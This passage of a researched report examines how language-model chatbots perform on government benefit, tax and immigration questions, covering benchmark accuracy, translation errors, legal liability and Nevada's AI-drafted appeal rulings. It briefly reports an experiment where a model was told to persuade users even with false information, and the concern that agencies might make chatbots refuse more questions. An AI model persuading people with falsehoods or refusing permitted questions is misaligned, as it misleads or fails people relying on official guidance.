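| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 99% or more |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 99% or more |
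| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 99% or more |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the 150 questions that five volunteers also answered, about 15 points below the volunteers. They were unpaid, knew the researchers personally and had no time limit. Someone searching in a hurry would probably do worse, so the table compares the models with careful people rather than typical ones.

A model gets a question right only if it judges all eight options correctly, so its score understates its accuracy on each option. If it judges each option correctly with probability *q*, and the judgements are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁸. The best model's score of 78.3% then corresponds to a *q* of about 97%, or one error in 33 options, and the human score of 92.7% to about 99%, or one error in 100. These figures are rough and may be off, because the judgements are not fully independent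 in practice.

Accuracy fell as the questions became more local. The ten models averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that local rules appear less often in the text that models learn from. The differences between countries were smaller, from 63.4% for the United States to 59.1% for Canada. The models also differed from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 22.5 points between federal and local questions, while GPT-5.4 gained 1.9. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of the federal questions but 93% of the local ones, which may explain why its accuracy did not fall. Frequent searching was not enough on its own, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time.

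### Why the models got questions wrong

To find the cause of each wrong answer, Liu and colleagues gave the model the official page that contained the answer, turned off its search and asked again. If the model was still wrong, they classed the original mistake as a comprehension failure. If it was now right, they checked the log of its first attempt. They classed the mistake as a search bypass if the model had not searched, a retrieval failure if it had searched but not found the official page, and a grounding failure if it had found the page but still answered wrongly.

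On average, 34.5% of the mistakes came from search bypass and 37.6% from retrieval failure, so in 72.1% of them the model did not have the right page when it answered. That share ranged from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, which nearly always searched, to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely did.

Comprehension failures made up only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.4 had the Australian page on childcare subsidy for children at secondary school, which says that such a child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated this rule correctly but then chose an option that covered any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision, and missed the option for children aged 13 or under. A parent who read only the conclusion might apply for a 15-year-old who does not qualify.

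Comprehension failures are probably more common in real use than this low share suggests, because the researchers wrote every question so that a single page, typically about 1,000 words, would answer it. Many real questions, such as the one about help with a new baby, need rules from several departments, and a model can have all the right pages and still combine them badly. The share of retrieval failures may also be somewhat too high, because the method checks for one particular page, and a model could have found the same rule on another.

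The links in an answer were a poor guide to whether it was correct. Depending on the model, an average of 63% to 71% of cited pages were on suitable government websites. GPT-5.4-mini was among the best on this measure but ranked seventh for accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was in the lower group for citations.

### From general assistants to official chatbots

The error rates in the CIVI table can't be assumed to apply to an agency's own chatbot, because the benchmark tests assistants that search the whole web. GOV.UK Chat and the MyCity chatbot searched collections that the government had chosen. A smaller collection makes the right page easier to find and excludes unofficial pages, but it may not contain the answer. Agencies can also prevent search bypasses, in which a chatbot answers without searching, by making a search compulsory.

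Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler design, closer to what many agencies use, in which the system searches once with the user's exact words and gives the model the top three results. This raised accuracy by less than one point over no search at all. Letting the model decide when to search, reword its query and try again raised it by 10 points. The simpler design searched the open web, so an agency with a well-indexed collection should do better. But the result suggests that retrieving documents does not by itself make a chatbot reliable.

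Multiple-choice questions also differ from the questions that members of the public ask. The public does not supply eight possible answers, and having the right one listed may help a model include a condition it would otherwise have left out. The carefully altered wrong options have the opposite effect, making the questions harder. The test questions are all in English and contain none of the vague or misspelled wording that the MyCity chatbot failed to handle.

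The ten models came out in 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the 15-point gap between the best model and careful people has probably narrowed. Mistakes caused by not searching or by searching badly may be the quickest to fix, because the models could already answer those questions correctly once they had the right page.

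## Can language models serve people who do not speak the official language?

The CIVI benchmark tested its models only in English. Nearly 28 million people in the United States have limited English, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities*, and they also claim benefits, pay tax and apply for immigration status. U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that gives governments technical help, reports in its toolkit *AI translation assistants for unemployment insurance benefits* (2024) that workers with limited English are half as likely to receive unemployment benefits as workers whose main language is English. Language may not explain the whole gap, because workers with limited English also more often hold non-traditional jobs, which complicate a claim.

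Before language models, agencies relied on interpreters and translated pages, or offered no language help. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) reports that an emergency call centre in Ohio used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, although 6.4% of local residents over the age of five speak English less than very well. Some of these residents probably manage a short call in English or ask a relative to ring, and others may not call at all. Translated pages could be poor. The Hmong version of a health insurance notice that Minnesota's human services department posted in February 2024 lacked parts of sentences, according to a reader quoted by Sahan Journal. In New Jersey, call centre staff noticed Hispanic workers paying private firms to file unemployment claims that they could have filed themselves for free.

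### One Spanish word in three kinds of service

An agency can use a model to translate its pages in advance, with a person checking the result. It can also use one to translate conversations as they happen, or to answer in the user's language from guidance written in another. The Spanish word *despedido* can cause problems in all three uses.

The Spanish word *despedido* can mean either laid off or fired, according to U.S. Digital Response's *Guidance For Word Choice*, but American unemployment insurance treats the two differently. A worker laid off because there is no more work normally qualifies for benefits, while one fired for some other reason, such as lateness, may lose them for a time if the reason was misconduct. If a translated form asks "¿Fue despedido?", a worker whose factory closed can truthfully answer yes, and the agency may then look for misconduct.

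The guide recommends *despedido con causa* for "fired". In the toolkit's example, the model's draft used a similar phrase but also included *despido justificado*, or "justified dismissal", as a synonym. A human editor cut the synonym and added the English word "fired" in brackets. The correction was useful because an employer can discharge someone for slow work without misconduct, and a worker who agrees that the dismissal was justified may seem to admit more than they would by answering the English form. If an agency translates pages in advance, the reviewer has to catch such a mistake only once. Errors still get through if the agency has nobody who reads the language well, or if it updates the English page but not the translation.

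In a live conversation, the worker might say "me despidieron" and the official might read "I was fired". Neither would notice the error, because neither knows both languages. Court and colleagues describe a service in Ohio that translates text messages to the emergency number and advertises 55 languages. Two native speakers tried it in September 2025, and both had trouble. The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers almost always text in Latin letters. A test with two local residents before launch could have found both faults. The supplier had given the emergency centre no accuracy data, and people who texted were not told that a machine was translating.

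A chatbot that answers directly has to match a Spanish question to an English passage and then write the answer in Spanish. If the search treats *despedido* as "fired", the model may receive the rules on misconduct and write a fluent answer to the wrong question. GOV.UK Chat relies on users to check the pages it links to, which does not help people who cannot read them. *A Graph-based RAG for Energy Efficiency Question Answering* (2025) tested this kind of system in Italian and English and found that translation errors reduced accuracy by 4.4%. Accuracy was also slightly below average when country-specific questions were in a different language from the source documents.

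General assistants may also assume the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and China's rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. A Chinese speaker in California could therefore get a competent account of China's system instead of the American one. Users can avoid this by naming the country, and an agency can largely prevent it by restricting its chatbot to its own guidance.

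### How much accuracy changes with language

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, isolated the effect of the source language. They gave five models the same passages in different languages, drawn from 559 English articles, and asked the same questions (about 23,000 in all). On average, scores were 0.077 lower in 16 other languages than in English. When the researchers used Portuguese as the baseline instead, the gap shrank to 0.016, so most of the loss seems to come from leaving English at all. The passages were general articles, and a payslip or a police report may be harder.

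Results on legal questions are less consistent. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that answers in English generally varied less between runs, but answers in other languages were sometimes more accurate. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models about articles of data protection law, in Arabic and English, and collected 372 answers. The models did not do consistently better in either language. Their accuracy depended far more on which law they were asked about. When asked which article covered a given matter, they were right 94% to 100% of the time on the EU's data protection law and 7% to 40% of the time on Saudi Arabia's. The models had to answer from memory, so an agency could probably remove much of the gap between the two laws by supplying the text.

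The table compares Alrajeh's results with those from *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small test of asylum questions published by Mozilla.ai. In that test, a Farsi-speaking researcher scored answers to the same 30 questions in each language from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and compliant with the test's policy).

| Test | Model | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law, accuracy | Nemotron-3-Super | 63% | 58% (Arabic) |
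| | GPT-OSS | 55% | 64% (Arabic) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% (Arabic) |
| Asylum questions, score out of 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 (Farsi) |
| | GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 (Farsi) |
| | Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 (Farsi) |

All three models' answers scored lower in Farsi, though the scores reflect one person's judgement. In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how long he had to appeal after a refusal. The models gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers sometimes differed. Someone who relies on the longer deadline when the shorter one applies may lose the right to appeal.

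*Lost in AI mistranslation*, by Respond Crisis Translation, describes a larger test of the same three models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers to questions that refugees ask, and they rated every model's answers worse in these languages than in English. The gaps were largest in Kurdish and Pashto, and some of the Kurdish output was nonsense. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the dataset behind these findings, reports that the evaluators did not always fully check names and laws, so its factual scores are less reliable than the rest.

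The linguists also did better than a language model doing the same job, flagging differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases against the model's 159. The model never answered "unsure". An agency that relies on a model to check its chatbot's Kurdish answers is therefore likely to miss problems.

All three models in that test are old, and the best commercial models may have closed much of the gap. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in all 24 official EU languages and found a large gap between widely used and less-used languages, but almost entirely in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This creates a trade-off for asylum authorities, because running a model on their own computers is an obvious way to keep claimants' data from a supplier. *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context* (Moerman, Tezcan and Macken, 2026) describes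 the same trade-off. It compared Google's Gemini Pro with a conventional translation system, adapted to asylum reception centres' own example sentences, on translation into 14 languages. The conventional system did better overall, but Gemini Pro beat it in six languages.

### Spanish on SNAP websites

*Invisible Barriers*, published by MJ Salas and colleagues in October 2025, reviewed the SNAP websites of the 50 US states and six territories. Only 11 of the 56 sites had a chatbot, and four of those supported Spanish, according to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information. The chatbots often failed to interpret nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. The study coded the chatbots' features and behaviour by hand and does not give an error rate for English or Spanish.

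New Jersey was among the states without a SNAP chatbot for residents. A report from the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) recommends piloting a bilingual chatbot there that would retrieve official guidance, be checked for quality separately in each language and give users a clear way to reach a person.

### Agencies that translate with models

Minnesota set up a central translation office in 2024 with six multilingual staff, who check translations produced with the help of ChatGPT. This has cut the time for a typical Spanish or Somali translation from two hours to about one, and for Hmong from four hours to two, according to Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026). OpenAI, the office's supplier, reports that the office handles 400 to 600 requests a month and estimates that it saves $120,000 to $140,000 a month on outside vendors. These figures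 do not show whether the translations contain more or fewer mistakes than before.

New Jersey's labour department tested translation quality in a pilot with U.S. Digital Response. Translation with a model was three times faster and scored above 90% for accuracy against expert human standards, and 11 Spanish speakers from six countries found very little difference between it and human translation. However, the organisations running the pilot also evaluated it, and 11 people are too few to reveal an uncommon error. Spanish is also one of the easier languages for a model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would translate into Haitian Creole.

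Government Technology's *New Jersey Offers AI Translation Tools to Other States* credits the state's AI translation with raising the share of applications made in Spanish from one in 120 to one in 44, which is doubtful. According to U.S. Digital Response, bilingual staff wrote the Spanish form and tested it with claimants before the state launched it in April 2024, and the state later explored generative AI to build on that work. Gillian Gutierrez, who directs the modernisation, told Government Technology that the state had decided the service should be "naturally bilingual, and not dependent on automated translation services". The increase is better evidence for a well-made Spanish form than for machine translation.

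### Mistranslation in asylum files

An asylum claimant may have to submit hundreds of documents in the official language. Respond Crisis Translation, which supplies human translators, reports that claimants who cannot afford a translator use machine translation, and that authorities often refuse their claims because of "inconsistencies" the software created. For example, if the software gives the wrong month for an arrest, the document contradicts what the claimant said at interview. The group says it documents and appeals such refusals, and submits expert declarations on language to reverse deportation orders.

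Similar reports go back several years. People of Color in Tech's *AI Translators Are Putting Afghan Asylum Claims At Risk* (2023) summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World into errors in Pashto and Dari, two Afghan languages. Neither account gives the number of refusals caused by mistranslation, and Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in the demand for human translators. The harm is plausible and probably under-recorded, since a claimant who cannot read the translation is unlikely to notice the mistake. A model that summarises an interpreted interview can add its own errors to the interpreter's.

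### The legal duty to provide language access

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires bodies that receive federal money to give people with limited English meaningful access to their programmes. The requirement covers the state agencies that run SNAP and unemployment insurance. In 2000, President Clinton's Executive Order 13166 extended the duty to federal agencies, including those responsible for Social Security and immigration.

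President Trump revoked that order on 1 March 2025 with Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language. Federal agencies may still offer services in other languages, but their heads now decide how much to offer (Migration Policy Institute). Title VI still binds the states, but on 15 April the Justice Department withdrew its guidance on how to comply (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*). Under that guidance, each body was supposed to weigh how many people with limited English it served, how often they came into contact with the programme, how important the service was, and what resources it had (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *EO designating English as the official language of the United States*).

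In July 2025 the Justice Department told agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows, and promised new guidance within 180 days. It also encouraged them to use AI and machine translation where help in other languages was still appropriate, the Washington Examiner reported. Federal policy thus promotes machine translation partly to reduce spending on language access.

Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the languages of the Treaties must receive an answer in that language. This right does not cover letters to a national benefits office. It also does not cover asylum claimants who write in Arabic or Pashto, which are not Treaty languages.

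### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

Supporters of machine translation compare it with what people get now, which is often no translation at all. New Jersey residents reportedly speak 128 languages besides English and Spanish, and Gutierrez points out that "there are only so many people who can speak Haitian Creole". A rough translation may be enough to protect a claim if it tells someone which office to visit or that a letter has a deadline.

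Court and colleagues reply that language models should not be compared with no help at all where the law already requires a qualified interpreter. The Ohio call centre had interpreters for voice calls, and its staff regarded texting as an additional option. But a local news report presented the new service as a replacement for interpreters. If agencies use it that way, people with limited English will get a worse service than before.

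People who do not speak the official language will also carry more of the risk of translation errors. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Translation Disclaimer* does not guarantee the accuracy of the Google translations on its site, and the IRS's *Executive Order 14224, Designating English as the Official Language* makes the English version of every federal document the authoritative one. People who cannot read the English version therefore have to rely on a translation that is not authoritative and whose accuracy the agency may not guarantee.

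The argument for imperfect translation is strongest for general information that an agency would otherwise publish only in English, particularly if a fluent reader checks it first. It is also fairly strong where a bilingual caseworker is present. Chen, Esposito and colleagues found in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that caseworkers who knew a client's language and culture could improve on the chatbot's translations. The argument is weakest for evidence in an asylum claim, because an unchecked mistranslation can make the claimant appear to be lying, whereas the claimant can explain a missing document at interview.

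## Who bears the loss when an official chatbot is wrong?

Suppose Anna receives a disability pension from the government and asks an official chatbot how much she can earn without losing it. The chatbot gives last year's limit, which was higher. She takes extra shifts and earns more than the current limit. The agency stops her pension for six months, which costs her $4,000, and adds a $400 penalty because she did not report the earnings in time. In the United States, Anna will usually bear the loss of the pension herself, though she has a better chance of escaping the penalty.

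### Estoppel against the US government

Under a doctrine called estoppel, a court can sometimes hold one private party to a statement that another reasonably relied on. Anna would argue that the agency told her one limit and cannot now enforce another.

The US Supreme Court rejected almost the same argument in Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990). Charles Richmond, a Navy welder who had retired because of poor eyesight, asked Navy staff how much he could earn from driving a school bus. They gave him an outdated rule, so he worked overtime and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. The Court held that federal money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment, because otherwise any official could spend public money by making a mistake. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone with Richmond's earnings. The Court also feared that agencies exposed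 to such claims would give the public less information. Both arguments apply at least as well when the wrong information comes from a chatbot instead of a clerk.

The result is similar when an official wrongly tells someone that they are ineligible. In Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), a Social Security official told a mother that she did not qualify for a benefit, so she applied late. The Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay for the months she had lost. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) cites a line of tax cases in which courts held that IRS publications do not bind the government, even when they are inaccurate.

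Emily Cauble explains in *Disclaimers* that a taxpayer who acted with reasonable cause and in good faith still owes the tax but can sometimes avoid a penalty. Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, takes the stricter view that wrong guidance does not help even with penalties. He may have in mind a different defence, called "reasonable basis", which requires a formal source such as a statute or a court decision. A chatbot's answer does not count as one.

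### Legitimate expectation and the ombudsman

British judges can hold a public body to a promise or a settled practice under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In ex parte Coughlan (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home after promising Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, that she could live there for life. Guidance to the public can also create an expectation, but the conditions are strict. Under ex parte MFK Underwriting (1990), a tax case, the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and the taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts. In Gaines-Cooper (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that a tax authority booklet could bind the authority in principle, but ruled that this one was not clear enough to support the taxpayers' claim.

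If Anna lived in Britain, she could point out that the chatbot answered a plain question with a definite figure. The department would reply that a warning beside the answer qualified it, and that the answer linked to a page with the right limit. Her case would be harder if the earnings limit is in legislation, because a court will not normally order a public body to do something a statute forbids. The doctrine is more useful where officials have a choice, such as whether to waive a penalty. Going to court could also easily cost more than the £4,000 at stake.

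Anna could complain for free to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which can investigate poor administration, including misleading advice, and recommend compensation. She would first have to complain to the department, and the ombudsman cannot force the government to pay. In March 2024 it recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 each for women whom the government had not properly informed about a rise in the state pension age. The government apologised that December but refused to pay. Anna might do better, because compensating one person with a transcript and a provable loss would cost far less. She would still have to show that the department had done something wrong, which may be hard if it had openly said that the chatbot makes mistakes. Her complaint would be stronger if the department had known about this particular mistake and not corrected it.

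### Why Air Canada had to pay

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could apply after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. As the UNC School of Government recounts, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

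A public body could hardly argue that its chatbot is a separate entity either. But the Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. Air Canada could also have honoured the chatbot's version of the policy at any time, because the policy and the money were its own. An agency is not free to set aside a limit fixed by law.

A court could in theory award Anna damages for a careless statement without changing the pension rules. In the United States, immunity usually prevents this, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation. Local governments' immunity is less certain. North Carolina's courts have not decided the question, and the UNC School of Government expects the answer to depend partly on whether a local government has waived its immunity by buying insurance and whether running a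 chatbot counts as a governmental function.

Even if agencies do not have to pay for mistakes, the fear of embarrassment might make them careful. Zelenak thought public ridicule was such a strong deterrent that the chance of a federal agency offering a generative chatbot was "practically nil". The launch of America.gov in September 2026 suggests that he overestimated this deterrent, and New York kept its MyCity chatbot online for nearly two years after the press reported its unlawful advice.

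### Simple answers and the full law

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied automated guidance for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to official procedure. In *Simplexity* (2025), they define their central concept, "simplexity", as presenting the law in clear, simple terms without pointing out its complexity or simplifying the law itself. A tool may leave out an exception or present a disputed rule as settled. People without a lawyer then treat the answer as the law, while the agency and the courts apply the full text.

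In one example retold by Cauble (2026), the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant leads a recent graduate to believe, wrongly, that the cost of a business degree is tax-deductible. If the IRS audits the graduate, it will disallow the deduction and may impose a penalty. In another, the assistant leads a student to report a swimming scholarship as income when she may not have needed to. An audit is unlikely to correct that mistake, because the government has no reason to challenge someone who pays too much. A richer taxpayer would have an adviser to catch either error. Cauble also found many examples of official tax information that was less accurate for people on lower incomes.

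The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed showed little concern. Some believed people did not rely on the tools, because the same information was on the agency's website. One said that none of the content "could ever be inaccurate", and that at worst a user might not get the answer they wanted. For a user whose case falls under an exception, there is little practical difference between receiving inaccurate information and not getting the answer they wanted.

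The tools in that study were decision trees and chatbots that did not generate their own answers, but a British test found the same problem in GOV.UK Chat. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for people who cannot afford tax advice, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest would not by itself require a tax return, since the threshold is £10,000, and added that other factors might. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax without receiving any money.

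Whether a third answer was right depended on facts the user had not given. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. The £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so another £3,000 from savings or rent would reverse the answer. The chatbot then suggested checking total income, but a user who stopped reading after the first sentence would have missed this.

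LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the 90% the government reports across all topics, though it tested fewer questions and did not publish a percentage. It considers the chatbot a useful starting point but not a substitute for reading the guidance, and it reminds users that they remain responsible for getting their tax right.

### Do people check, and do warnings help?

Leaving responsibility with users makes sense only if they can tell when to doubt an answer. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been refused at least once. They tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o and an official policy manual, with warnings about errors on screen and from the interviewers. Participants thought a system they trusted would make applying less burdensome. The researchers suspected some of this trust was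 excessive, because participants often chose between a caseworker and the chatbot without clear evidence about either. The ten came from a Reddit forum and nine had degrees, so they don't represent SNAP applicants as a whole.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how often people follow bad advice. In the first, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model, learning the right answer after each discussion. An assistant that had been wrong all four times before still persuaded 61% of its users on the fifth question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right.

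Without feedback, participants followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. Anna also gets no feedback until the agency stops her pension. The experiment probably overstates the danger of an official chatbot, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, even with false information. All participants in the first experiment had read that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. There was no comparison group without this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

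In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six trivia questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search to make checking easy. The chatbot was right half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. It showed that 82 people consulted a source other than AI for every question, and 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked less, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to who checked. A friendly tone with emojis roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer.

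GOV.UK Chat relies on users opening the links in its answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, pages linked in the chatbot's answers made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, although the search button may have drawn people away from the links. Visiting more web pages did not make participants more accurate. The researchers deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a visit to the right GOV.UK page should help more.

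People may also not understand warnings about legal responsibility. The IRS assistant's disclaimer says that its answers are not "written advice" under section 6404(f) of the tax code. That section cancels penalties caused by certain written advice from IRS staff, but few taxpayers would know this. Blank and Osofsky, in *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, think that agencies keep such wording vague because they want neither to mislead people nor to discourage them from using the tool.

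Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 US adults about imaginary taxpayers who used the assistant, an IRS publication or the helpline. Depending on the scenario, 29% to 95% interpreted the guidance in a way that did not, or might not, match the law, and most of these people were very or extremely confident. Of those shown an overly pessimistic answer from the assistant, 56% in one scenario and 48% in the other wrongly thought the taxpayer would get extra time to correct the return. One respondent asked what the point of IRS advice was if the agency was not responsible for it.

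A clearer warning would at least tell Anna that she is taking the risk. But even if it did not change what users do, it would strengthen the agency's defence, particularly in Britain, where a qualified statement is less likely to create a legitimate expectation.

### Transcripts, penalty relief and binding answers

Blank and Osofsky want agencies to let users download a dated record of every question and answer. Anna needs this record more than a user of an older tool would, because a language model may answer differently if she asks again. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, but people who don't expect a dispute are unlikely to do so. Blank and Osofsky suggest that an agency could ask for a name and date of birth before issuing the record, but the loss of privacy might deter someone with a question about immigration status or undeclared earnings. The record can also harm the user's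 case by showing that she left out an important fact, and it is of limited use unless the law gives some weight to what the chatbot said.

Penalty relief would give it that weight. Under Blank and Osofsky's proposal, anyone who reasonably relied on an official tool could use its answer as a defence against a penalty. Anna would save $400 but still lose her $4,000 pension, so the rule set by Congress would stay intact. People could enter false details or keep rewording a question until the chatbot gave a convenient answer, but the requirement that reliance be reasonable deals with much of this, and a full transcript would expose repeated attempts. The objections to this remedy are weaker than those to the other two.

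The most ambitious remedy is to make answers binding. Blank and Osofsky would do this only for statements that a tool gives every user in the same words. They exclude answers that depend on details the user enters, because those details may be wrong or dishonest. They argue that binding answers would be fairer to people without lawyers and would make officials more careful. But their argument covers only statements that do not conflict with formal law, so it would not help Anna, whose chatbot gave the wrong limit. The remedy also suits scripted tools better than language models, which write a new answer each time.

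Making a chatbot's answers binding can also harm third parties. The UNC School of Government gives the hypothetical example of a resident who builds a small second home in her backyard after a city chatbot wrongly advises her about whether she needs a permit. If the answer bound the city, the neighbours might have to live with an unsafe building. Agencies might also make their chatbots refuse more questions. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in Richmond's case.

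Legislators can make narrower exceptions, as Congress has done for Social Security. Someone who failed to apply because an employee misinformed them can receive benefits as if they had applied on the date they were misinformed. Extending this rule to chatbots would help people who are wrongly told they don't qualify.

Anna's case would need a different remedy, such as a fund that compensates people for serious, documented losses without changing the rule. If 20 of every 10,000 answers each cost somebody £2,000, full compensation would average £4 per answer. The agency would then have a financial reason to find and fix those 20 errors first.

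## How are language models used in decisions on benefits?

Nevada uses a language model to draft rulings on whether unemployed people receive benefits. Other states are buying AI software to check food assistance cases, although some of it is not a language model.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Anyone who disagrees with a decision on unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, an official at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). In a hypothetical case, a warehouse fires a worker for missing three shifts, and the state denies her benefits for misconduct. At the hearing, she says she was ill and submits a doctor's note, and her employer submits a written warning. The referee then has 30 days to issue a decision.

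With the new tool, software transcribes the Zoom hearing. The transcript and documents go to a model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI applications. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024), the tool uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a collection of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee checks the draft and either signs or revises it.

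If the referee disagrees with the draft, DETR investigates the discrepancy. This should help the agency find faults in the tool, but it also gives a busy referee a small reason to sign the draft. Michigan's consultants had proposed a similar deterrent, requiring a manager's approval to overrule MiDAS.

DETR wanted the tool because the pandemic had left it with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. The backlog had fallen to just over 10,000 by June 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, and to under 5,000 by September. The state did not approve the contract with Google until August, so referees cleared most of the backlog without the tool.

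*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) puts the contract's value at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the total price had reached $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

### Why the rollout took so long

The contract required a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the tool's decision correct. DETR tested it on old appeals, and disappointing accuracy delayed the launch. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

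Missing evidence is harder for a referee to notice than a wrong citation, which the referee can check by looking up the law. If the draft in the warehouse case left out the doctor's note, it would still read as a complete and well-reasoned ruling about a worker who ignored a warning. To notice the omission, the referee would have to remember the note or go back to the file. A mistake at this stage can be hard to undo, because a court reviewing the case generally has to accept the referee's findings of fact.

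It is uncertain how many of the wrong drafts referees would catch. The 90% target also doesn't separate wrongful refusals from wrongful awards, which affect the claimant very differently, or show whether the tool is worse than a person. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment insurance at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should launch such tools only if they are at least as good as a human. DETR could test this by having two referees separately decide the same old appeals. If they agreed only 90% of the time, a tool that matched them equally often would look much better than 90% alone suggests.

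### How much time does the tool save?

DETR's time estimates have changed. In 2024 it estimated that the tool took five minutes to do work that took a referee three hours. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, its chief information officer, gave Route Fifty the figures in the second row of the table for *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. In March 2026 a spokesperson gave an estimate that included much more time for review.

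| Date of estimate | Without the tool | Tool's draft | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | Not included |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

According to the latest figures, an appeal that used to take three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes, but a simple one that used to take 10 minutes would take longer. The total time saved depends on how many appeals are complex.

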